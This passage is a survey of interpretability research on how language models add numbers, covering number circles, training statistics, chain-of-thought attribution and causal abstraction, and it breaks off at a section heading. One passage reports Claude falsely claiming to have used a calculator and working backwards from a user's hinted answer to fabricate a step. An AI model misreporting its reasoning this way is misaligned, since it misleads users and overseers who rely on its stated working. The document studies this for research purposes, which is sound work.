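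This makes sense for finding the components, but the resulting account covers only correct answers. Exact addition of angles does not explain why GPT-J gets about a fifth of its sums wrong, or why it does worse with large numbers. The helix account could predict these kinds of mistakes if it specified which circle is unreliable. If the period-10 circle were slightly off, GPT-J might answer 94 or 96 to 36+59. If the fast circles were accurate but the period-100 circle was not, 85 or 105 would be more likely.

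Researchers could then take a sum that GPT-J gets wrong and correct only its position on the suspect circle. If the answer became right, they would have found the cause of that mistake. Harding proposed testing for misrepresentation in this way. Feucht and colleagues came close to this when they swapped representations from wrongly answered calendar questions into plain sums.

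## Why training produces these number representations

Knowing every step GPT-J takes to add 36 and 59 would not explain why it learned those steps. Researchers identify the steps by intervening on the trained network, but to find out why it learned them, they change the training text, the architecture or the task and see what the network learns instead. Knowing why the model learned a method would not reveal how the method works either, just as nobody could work out column addition from the fact that people probably count in tens because they have ten fingers.

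Knowing how a model does arithmetic sometimes helps explain why training produced that method, and vice versa. If only one method can solve a training task, we can infer the method from the task. This is rare, since even modular addition can be solved by both the Clock and the Pizza methods. If the model relied on a mechanism during training, that reliance helps explain why the mechanism is there, because training strengthens whatever improves predictions. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Pythia relied on heuristic neurons by removing them at successive stages of training. If a model never uses a circular representation of numbers, something else must explain why it formed.

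### Periodic features with and without readable digits

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every model it tested. The models included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, such as Mamba, and two older methods, GloVe and FastText, which give each word one fixed vector. The same strong waves appear in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

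A strong wave with period 10 does not guarantee that anything can read a number's last digit from its embedding. Fu and colleagues proved this with an artificial embedding that places every number on a line. For period 10, the position of the number *n* is

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

so 36 sits at 6*A* + 3*B*. If *B* is tiny, all numbers ending in 6 sit close together, and nine boundaries separate the ten possible digits. If *B* is more than nine times *A*, the numbers stand in their usual order and the digits alternate all along the line. The wave is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends on *A* alone. It measures how far apart the averages of the ten groups are, and ignores how widely each group spreads.

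The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained several models, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained linear probes to read each number's remainder after division by *T*, and scored them so that 0 means chance and 100% means perfect:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

For the last digit, the transformer scored 85% and Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 78%. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored near zero even though its period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's. Letting each layer add to a residual stream, as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's score to 39%. Training the transformer with the AdamW optimizer instead of Muon lowered its score from 85% to 72%.

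Fu and colleagues also altered what the transformer could learn from the text:

| Change in training | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible at once | 77.2% |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only one number visible at once | 45.0% |
| Context cut to 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random one, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

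The waves were nearly the same in every case, so number frequencies alone are enough to produce them. Whether digits can be read from the representations also depends on which words and numbers occur together.

Fu et al. criticise Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. for inferring modular structure from waves. This is only partly fair, because both teams also removed waves and measured the damage. Fu et al.'s own probes show only that the digits are available to the rest of the model. The ordinary transformer learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on random numbers. This may be because the digits help, but the second model had also missed everything else that context teaches about numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* gives more direct evidence, since adjusting the embeddings to fit a wave pattern more closely reduced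 models' errors in elementary arithmetic.

### Circles that the task requires

When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, the result depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers. With numbers of up to nine digits and three digits per token, the models developed waves and nearly perfect probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. When sums stayed below 1,000, so every answer was a single token, the waves varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and probe scores were near chance.

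The reason is that a long sum contains modular addition. Each token of the answer must satisfy

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000$$

A sum like 36+59 never wraps around when its answer, 95, is a single token, so training on such sums would not have forced GPT-J to represent numbers on circles. GPT-J more likely learned these circular representations from ordinary text or from longer numbers.

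The number base matters as well. Training on sums in base 15 produced readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are each the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor, so the task splits into two simpler ones. This can't fully explain when circles appear, since small networks also learn them for the primes 59 and 113.

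Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trace the circles in such small networks to the rules of addition that *x*+*y* equals *y*+*x* and that the grouping of three numbers doesn't change their sum. In their experiments a network first memorised the training sums, then began to satisfy these rules on unseen sums, and only later arranged its embeddings in circles. Accuracy on unseen sums became perfect once violations of the rules fell below a rough threshold. This is partly true by definition, because a network that adds correctly must satisfy the rules. Better evidence is that training networks to satisfy the rules made them generalise sooner. But the Clock and the Pizza both satisfy the same rules, so this explanation of why circles appear doesn't show how the network uses them to add.

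### From word statistics to a circle of months

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived a circular representation from the statistics of text, without any arithmetic task. Their argument is about word embeddings and has five steps.

1. Count how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and compare this with what chance would give. The result is a table with the entries

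$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

2. Methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose main directions are the strongest patterns in this table, its leading eigenvectors.

3. For months, an entry depends almost entirely on the time between the two. April and June are associated about as strongly as September and November. Each row of the table is therefore the row above it, shifted by one place.

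4. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves, which come in pairs of a sine and a cosine with the same frequency.

5. The association between months falls off smoothly with distance, which makes the slowest wave the strongest. Its sine and cosine go through one cycle a year and place the twelve months on a circle. Faster, weaker waves add ripples.

Karkada and colleagues also derived the size of each wave. If the association falls exponentially with distance, the wave with *n* cycles a year has the amplitude

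$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where σ is larger when the association falls more slowly. With σ = 1, the yearly wave is 1.9 times as large as the half-yearly one. The predicted shapes closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of a large language model, although the proof covers only the former.

Even deleting every association between two months from the table did not remove the circle. Many other words are seasonal, so "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

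Karkada and colleagues treat the origin of such shapes and their use in computation as separate research questions. The distinction matters for months, because Llama 3.1 represents them in the circle that this theory predicts but apparently doesn't add months by moving around it.

The number helix is harder for the theory to explain, and nobody has yet derived the full helix from word statistics. An association that falls smoothly with distance produces slow waves, not a circle with period 10. For that circle to form, numbers with the same last digit would have to be more strongly associated than distance alone would make them. Pairwise statistics do seem to supply some of this extra association, since word2vec scored 29% on Fu and colleagues' test for the last digit, but the transformer's score of 85% must depend on more than pairwise statistics.

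Training on text can produce periodic number features in a model even if the training never requires addition. Finding a helix at the token "36" is therefore weak evidence about how a model computes 36+59 until an intervention shows that the model uses the helix in the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed this for the encodings of the two numbers, but not for the step that combines them.

### Common numbers and common procedures

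If training text shapes a model's arithmetic, the model should do better on numbers and procedures that are common in the text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, whose training text is public. They gave it two worked examples, then asked it to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number up to 50. It got 88.2% of the sums right, and its accuracy was 16.8 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. It got 35.9% of the products right, and the same gap was 77.6 points.

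Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. But size alone can't explain why GPT-J did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23. The helix account could fit this difference if rarer numbers have less accurate positions on the circles, and the heuristics account could fit it if fewer neurons support rarer numbers.

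McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted such effects from the training objective. A model that predicts text has to find a probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

For a sum, the first factor should rule out every answer but one. If the model has learned that factor imperfectly and gives two answers similar probability, the second factor favours the more common number.

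In one study, GPT-4 computed (9/5)*x* + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, correctly in 33% of cases, but never got the equally simple (7/5)*x* + 31 right. GPT-4 may have memorised some temperature pairs, so the result doesn't show that it had learned the common formula as a procedure. When it counted the words in a list, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is in web text than with the number's size (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70).

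*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer model, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. o1 did about equally well on the two formulas and used about the same number of tokens for each. But frequency still mattered in harder tasks outside arithmetic. When o1 decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for improbable messages to 92% for probable ones.

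The accuracy of models that answer directly still depends heavily on the format of a sum. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models without chat training, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The more the neurons important for English sums overlapped with those important for digits, the better a model did in English (*r* = 0.75). Sums in Italian words are presumably rare in training text, but de Varda and colleagues did not measure frequency, and the formats also differ in how they are split into tokens.

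The training text may also influence how models handle single digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that small digits are more common than large ones in OLMo 2's training text, and that the model's neurons show a similar skew. The first wrong digit in an answer is skewed even more strongly towards small digits. This is consistent with the idea that a model falls back on common outputs when its calculation is unreliable.

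### Similar representations and similar reasoning

Different language models represent numbers in unusually similar ways. Štefánik and colleagues compared eight models and found that the similarities between number representations were more consistent across models than the similarities between representations of 1,000 random tokens. This does not by itself show that the models also calculate in the same way.

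In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested this kind of inference on 16 models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, a score that reaches 1 when two models arrange the same problems in the same way. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

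Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to each other, while trained models scored only 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the shared architecture rather than from training.

Usama and Chang also argue that models share information they don't use. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed just 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems that most models solved. These results are weak evidence about number representations, because a model could make no use of a signal about whether its answer will be correct and still depend on its encoding of 36. The drop in similarity after the dividing layer is also indirect evidence about reasoning, since models could carry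 out the same steps in differently arranged states.

One of Usama and Chang's main findings was that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. This held in every subject except mathematics, though the difference was negligible for common sense. On school mathematics problems, models were more alike on those that most of them solved (0.89, compared with 0.76 on the hard ones). They suggest, after the fact, that successful models have to converge because arithmetic has few correct algorithms. However, networks have learned a variety of methods for addition alone, which counts against this explanation.

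## From single sums to word problems, written reasoning and proofs

The explanations of 36+59 cover two numbers, one operator and, in most cases, a single forward pass. People give language models much longer problems, in which the model has to work out what to calculate, write down intermediate results and check them. These explanations might cover a large part of that work if it consists mostly of small calculations, but very little of it if the hard part is choosing which calculations to do.

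### Sums of three numbers

Llama 3 8B answers sums like 36+59+21 in one forward pass and gets 99.4% of them right. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found that the model doesn't need to add 36 and 59 when it reads "59" and store 95 there until it adds 21.

They stopped the earlier tokens from using information about one another. After the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, they replaced the state at each token with an average:

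$$\tilde x_t = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\big[m(x', t, L)\big]$$

Here *m*(*x′*, *t*, *L*) is the state at token *t* after *L* layers on the prompt *x′*, and the average is over prompts with the same token in the same position. For the token "59", these are sums with 59 as the second number and many different first numbers. The averaged state still encodes the number 59 and that the prompt is a sum of three numbers, but it contains no information about 36. If the model had stored 95, the sum of 36 and 59, at that token, averaging would have erased it.

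In the next two layers, only the last token could read from the others. After that, every token could read only from itself and from the marker that opens the text. The reduced model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved. In a separate test on the full model, the researchers stopped the last token from reading the others in layer 15 alone, and performance dropped sharply on every task. Llama therefore seems to collect all three numbers at the last token in layers 15 and 16 and to combine them there. This agrees with Feucht and colleagues, who located the addition in layer 18 of Llama 3.1. Five of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 were enough for 95.5% accuracy, and three heads each attended to a different number.

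The experiment doesn't show whether, at the last token, the model adds all three numbers at once or forms a partial sum first. Number circles could support either method. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 36, 59 and 21 are at 216°, 324° and 36°. These angles add up to 576°, which is a full turn plus 216°. The answer, 116, is at 216°, as is every number ending in 6.

The pattern is also clearest in models that answer reliably. Llama 3.1 solved 97.7% of expressions of the form *a*−*b*+*c*, and its reduced version reproduced 97% of those correct answers. Llama 3 8B solved only 29.6%, and its reduced version reproduced 31% of the correct answers. GPT-J and Pythia were too weak at three-number sums to test. On ordinary addition, their reduced versions needed seven or eight transfer layers and reproduced less than two thirds of the correct answers.

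The three-number tests used only addition and subtraction. Lindsey and colleagues also examined (4+5)×3 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Here 9 is an intermediate value, but it would be the answer if the model only had to add 4 and 5. The features that add 4 and 5 can't determine whether the model should output 9 or multiply it by 3. Another part of the model has to detect the multiplication and route the 9 to it, and an explanation of addition alone doesn't cover that part.

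### One addition module for numbers and variables

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, studied this kind of routing in a network small enough to inspect in full. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers. For example, the network might see the assignments *c*=1, *b*=17 and *a*=42 and have to compute *b*+19, which is 36. It does this in three steps:

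1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the letter before it, so 17 picks up the label *b*. The "=" token attends to the two items it has to add, *b* and 19.
2. In the second layer, "=" attends to the number that carries the label *b*, and to 19 directly. It adds the vectors for 17 and 19.
3. The MLP turns this combined vector into the answer.

The MLP received almost the same vector whether the input was 17+19 or *b*+19. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the MLP, the last part of the network, and gave it every possible pair of numbers, it produced the right sum for 99.94% of them. Its neurons have the form of a wave in one number plus a wave in the other, which McCracken and colleagues also found in networks that only do modular addition.

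This arrangement let the network solve problems unlike those it had trained on. The researchers had removed about 30% of number pairs from training in every form. If 1+3 was missing, for example, *c*+3 with *c*=1 was missing too. The network got 99.4% of those sums right, and 99.6% of sums in which a letter appeared on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training.

The order of learning also suggests that addition and lookup are separate. The network learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up letters. For a long time it failed whenever *b* was the second item, because "=" did not attend properly to *b* in that position. Its addition was already accurate, so these mistakes came entirely from the lookup.

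However, the design made reuse likely, because Exoo and colleagues had removed the first layer's MLP, which the task didn't need, and left only one MLP that could do the addition. That MLP could still have used different neurons for letters and numbers, but the nearly identical input vectors show that it did not. A language model with dozens of MLPs has more room to learn the same operation several times. Exoo and colleagues also analysed the internal steps of only one training run, though a second run improved in similar stages.

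### Word problems

Mamidanna and colleagues tested their reduced version of Llama 3 8B on the same sums posed in other ways. The table shows how many of the full model's correct answers the reduced version also gave.

| Form of the question | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| "The sum of 36 and 59 is" | 100% | 100% |
| A question such as "What is the sum of 36 and 59?" | 100% | 100% |
| A story about John's and Jane's cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
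| Python code that assigns two variables and prints the result | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The full model answered almost all of these problems correctly, so the failures come from the reduction. The reduced version could still complete "The sum of 36 and 59 is", so putting a sum into words is not enough to make it fail. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that stories and code require additional components for understanding language or programs.

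The result may show only that Llama passes numbers through other tokens before they reach the last one, which the reduced model prevents. The averages came from prompts for the same task with different numbers, so they should have preserved each sentence's meaning. But they would have erased any trace of 36 at other tokens, such as the word "cookies" after it or a later mention of the variable *a*.

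Naganna and colleagues found that many of the same neurons in late layers promote the answer whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code. The two studies suggest that Llama finishes all these calculations in a similar way but combines the numbers differently. Neither explains how a model selects addition or subtraction for a word problem. Choosing the operation is harder when a problem mentions irrelevant quantities than when Jane and John simply pool their cookies.

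温, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Reasoning in Large Language Models using Game-Theoretic Interactions*, offer a rival form of explanation that starts from the words of the problem. They divide the model's output score into contributions from combinations of input words. In game theory, the usual definition of such an interaction between two words *i* and *j* is

$$I(i,j) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

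where *v* is the score when the model sees only the words in brackets. Suppose the answer "95" scores 1 when the model sees neither number, 2 when it sees only 36, 2 when it sees only 59, and 9 when it sees both. The interaction is 9−2−2+1=6, which is the part of the score that requires both numbers.

According to 温 and colleagues, models solve one-operator problems through interactions between numbers and operators and among many words at once. Models that are bad at such problems rely more on background words. In two-operator problems, interactions between the operators and among the numbers become important.

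This approach extends easily to stories, because every word can take part in an interaction, and it could reveal that a model ignores the word "gave". It can show which words an answer depends on. Unlike the helix or the heuristics, though, it doesn't show how the model represents 36 or turns it into 95, because interactions in the output score depend only on the scores. A model that adds on circles and a model that looks up a memorised table would have identical interactions if they gave identical scores to every partial prompt.

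### What written working changes

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token of this text becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a whole solution *y* to a question *x* is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor comes from one forward pass, and different passes may do quite different things. Suppose a model solves 36+59 by writing out column addition:

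| What it writes next | What the forward pass has to do |
|---|---|
| "15", after "6+9=" | Add two digits |
| "1", after "carry the" | Copy the first digit of 15 |
| "9", after "3+5+1=" | Add three digits |
| "95", as the answer | Copy 9 and 5 from the earlier lines |

Only two of these passes do any addition, and their sums are easier than 36+59. Because the model writes down its carries, it doesn't need the lookahead that causes trouble in long numbers, but it does have to find the right digits in its own text and identify which column comes next. Explaining the solution therefore means explaining several small steps of addition and copying, and how the model chooses each next line.

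A model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues show why by comparing calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph showed that it got 0.8 by computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched the internal one.

In two other cases, Claude needed the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph suggested that it was guessing. In the other, the person had said that they got 4 as the final answer. Claude's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph showed that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine. The true value is about 0.755.

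Claude's 0.8 may still have affected what it wrote next. A written step can influence the answer without accurately showing where the step came from, and tests of influence don't detect when this happens. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) proposes such a test, which slightly changes the numbers in a step and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the step counts as "true thinking", and if not, as "decorative". If Claude multiplied whatever cosine it had written by 5, the invented 0.8 would count as true thinking.

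### Which sentences decide the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences in a chain of thought that most affect its outcome. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

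For each sentence *S*, they let the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They kept only the continuations in which the model replaced *S* with a sentence *T* of clearly different meaning, and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

*A* is the final answer when the original sentence is kept, and *A′* is the final answer when it is replaced. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* is zero when *A* and *A′* have the same distribution and grows as their distributions differ more.

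Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", had more influence than sentences that calculated, even though about a third of all sentences were calculations. Calculations matter most in an older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately. Both rankings make sense because a calculation supplies a number that the answer needs, but the model will usually do the same calculation anyway once it has a plan.

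In one of the problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and its chances of ending with the right answer rose sharply. It got 419,430, which needs 19 bits, noted the conflict with 20, checked its work and found that the leading 6 needs only three bits (110), not four. The multiplication that led to 20 was correct. A perfect account of the model's arithmetic would predict that it writes 20 after "5×4=", but not that it would use this shortcut or later recheck the result.

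These results do not show that arithmetic is unimportant, because the method measures what could have gone differently. If a model never made a calculation error, its calculations would show almost no effect. The selection of problems also affects the results, since a model may solve a problem only half the time because it sometimes picks the wrong approach. The ranking could be reversed on long multiplications that involve no choice of method.

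Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads, mostly in later layers, focus on a few earlier sentences, often plans, checks and expressions of doubt. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. They also blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results agreed only modestly with those from resampling (an average rank correlation of 0.20), and they acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in an unusual state.

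Later work casts doubt on how well the blocking scores track the logic of a solution. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the scores with the links between steps in the written argument, using competition problems solved by QwQ-32B. The scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. The chains of influence that Bogdan and colleagues traced through the base-16 solution may therefore partly reflect how close the steps are in the text.

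Researchers also disagree about whether one written solution is enough to study. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that it is not, because the model could have written many others. It reports small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks from edits the model would not have made itself, and recommends resampling instead.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deliberately work with a single solution. They remove one sentence at a time and measure how much less likely the model finds each later sentence. They then fit a linear formula:

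$$\log P(y_t) \approx \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau) + \gamma_t$$

The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if not, so α and β measure how much each sentence of the question and solution contributes. On school mathematics problems, these weights matched the model's behaviour better than Bogdan and colleagues' blocking method did, by up to 15% to 30% depending on the model. The two positions are compatible, since Wei and colleagues ask why a given sentence follows from this text, while resampling shows how the solution might otherwise have gone.

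Wei and colleagues distinguish both from the level of internal mechanisms, which they don't address. A weight might show that the line "6+9=15" makes "carry the 1" more likely, but not how the model represents the 15 or which components pick out the 1.

### What models now prove

Models have moved far beyond school mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had resolved an open geometry problem about unit distances. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built it into a system that searches through proof strategies. In September, as Quanta Magazine reported, 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the result.

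On 6 October, OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, most of them open questions that an unreleased model had solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results. One manuscript listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colours.

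Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments. The proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room one needs to turn a needle. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the proof's key step is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

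OpenAI has published much more about these results than about how its models found them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the October manuscripts came with Lean proofs for many of them, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, the number of problems attempted and estimates of computing time. Leech and colleagues object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces" because the summaries are compressed descriptions of the model's attempts. None of this material describes the model's internal states, and outside researchers can't patch or ablate the model because they don't have a copy of it.

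Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, which guarantees the result however the model arrived at it. But the proof can't show why the model tried a particular auxiliary equation or which other ideas it abandoned.

The length of the solutions is another obstacle. The average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between 1 and 20 million tokens. Bogdan and colleagues' solutions averaged 4,208 tokens. If its sentences were as long as theirs, a million-token solution would have about 34,000 sentences. Continuing it 100 times from each sentence would take about 1.7 trillion tokens. Removing one sentence at a time, as Wei and colleagues do, would take only about 34,000 forward passes, but each pass would cover the whole text.

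### Whether accounts of addition scale up

Models reuse their arithmetic, which is one reason to think that these accounts scale up. Exoo and colleagues' network sends numbers and variables to the same module. Llama adds months and hours with neurons that also handle plain sums, and Claude uses a lookup feature for 6+9 to predict the year of a journal volume. If larger abilities consist of such modules and the connections between them, researchers can explain those abilities piece by piece. For example, they could cover sums with variables by combining an account of how a model looks up a variable with an account of how it adds.

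In all these cases, however, the model reuses its addition mechanism to do addition. None of them shows addition neurons helping a model to choose a method, notice that two results disagree or abandon an approach. The October proofs and the much easier base-16 problem both depended on such abilities. A processor adds constantly while it runs a chess program, but a complete account of its adding circuits would not explain why the program chose a particular move.

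This comparison doesn't rule out that models use similar mechanisms to choose a method. In *Assign and Add*, the mechanism that looks up variables is a modified induction head, a general copying mechanism that is common in large language models and isn't specific to numbers. Planning and checking might also consist of simple representations that attention moves and MLPs transform. If so, the methods developed to study addition would still apply, even if planning and checking didn't use circles or lookup tables.

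There is good evidence of reuse in the small calculations inside a solution, but the evidence about choosing and checking comes mostly from written text. Some internal evidence exists, as Bogdan and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions in a model's activations for steering planning and backtracking. But steering a model towards backtracking in general doesn't explain why it went back to check this particular 20.

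A stronger test would resemble the swaps between sums and months. Researchers could record the model's state just before it starts converting a number to decimal, then copy part of that state into a different problem. If the model then used the same method on the new problem's numbers, they would have found a representation of the method that is separate from the arithmetic. If it repeated the old numbers, or switched methods no more often than after a random swap, they would have to look for such a representation elsewhere.

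## When different explanations pass the same causal tests

Researchers have explained addition in Llama with number circles and with heuristic neurons, and addition in small networks with the Clock and the Pizza. Interventions support all of these explanations. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm, roughly, if swapping the network's internal states changes its output as expected from the algorithm. Very different algorithms can pass this test in the same network, so passing may not show which of them the network uses.

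### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the theory with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose we think that it adds *x* and *y* first, stores the result at some location *L*, and then adds *z*. To test this, we run the network on 4+5+6, save the state at *L*, and copy it into a run on 1+2+3. The stored sum should now be 9 instead of 3, so the network should answer 9+3=12. In general, the swap should give

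$$N_{L\leftarrow(x',y',z')}(x,y,z) = x'+y'+z$$

for every pair of inputs, which makes a million pairs. If it always does, and a similar test succeeds for the location that stores *z*, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

One successful swap is weak evidence that the network stores *x*+*y* at *L*, because a network that stored *y*+*z* there would also answer 12 (1+11), as would one that stored *x*+*z* (10+2). Copying from 4+6+9 instead distinguishes the three hypotheses, since the network would answer 13 if it stored *x*+*y*, 16 if it stored *y*+*z*, and 15 if it stored *x*+*z*. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares these three partial sums in GPT-2 small, along with the possibilities that a layer has added nothing yet or has already added all three numbers.

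The theory also has to connect the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under matching interventions without showing where the network represents each variable. A stricter version of the theory gives every variable its own group of neurons, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons and store several variables in the same ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow us to re-express the network's state in new coordinates, without losing information, before assigning groups of coordinates to variables. In one small trained network, researchers could not match an algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but rotating the coordinates was enough to reveal them. Distributed alignment search, the method Feucht and colleagues used on Llama, looks for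 such a rotation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for any physical system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. Earlier accounts required only a mapping from the system's states to the program's states. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that almost anything would then run almost any program. Causal abstraction also requires the system to respond correctly to changes that never happen in ordinary operation. The defence relies on the view that explaining something means knowing what would happen if things were different, such as what a model would answer to 36+59 if it lost the carry.

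### Two programs that agree on every input

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of two programs that produce the same outputs through different steps. Each takes four binary digits and returns yes if the digits match in both the first pair and the last pair, or in neither. For 1, 1, 0, 1 the answer is no, because the first two digits match and the last two don't.

One program checks the first pair, checks the last pair, and compares the results. The other also records whether the first pair matches, but it works out the answer from all four digits at once and never uses the record. They agree on all 16 inputs. But if we change the record for 1, 1, 0, 1 from "match" to "no match", the first program changes its answer from no to yes, while the second still answers no.

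A more elaborate translation removes this difference. In the program that ignores its record, we can still recover whether the last pair matches by comparing the record with the answer. To imitate a change to the first pair, we have to change the record and rewrite the rule for the answer so that the answer depends only on the last two digits. If we allow this, the program counts as an implementation of the pairwise algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that result, although they acknowledge a strong intuition that the program doesn't really work that way.

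Explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation to match the model's internal steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it to mean that, at each layer, the intermediate state the explanation predicts should closely match the model's own. They also argue that every model has a single ideal explanation of this kind.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, doubt that layers are the right units, because a network can spread one computation over several layers or compress several steps into one. They ask instead that the description of each component be detailed enough to rebuild what the component does:

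$$d(f, \hat f) \le \epsilon$$

Here *f* is the component's actual function, *f̂* is the function rebuilt from the description, and *d* measures the difference between them. The description "a mathematical function" fits every component, so we can't use it to rebuild any particular one. For the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1, "has a period of 10" is also too little, because we would need to know where each neuron's wave peaks and how strong it is. The requirement applies only to a chosen set of inputs, so a description may be faithful for two-digit sums but not for longer ones.

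### Maps that can fit anything

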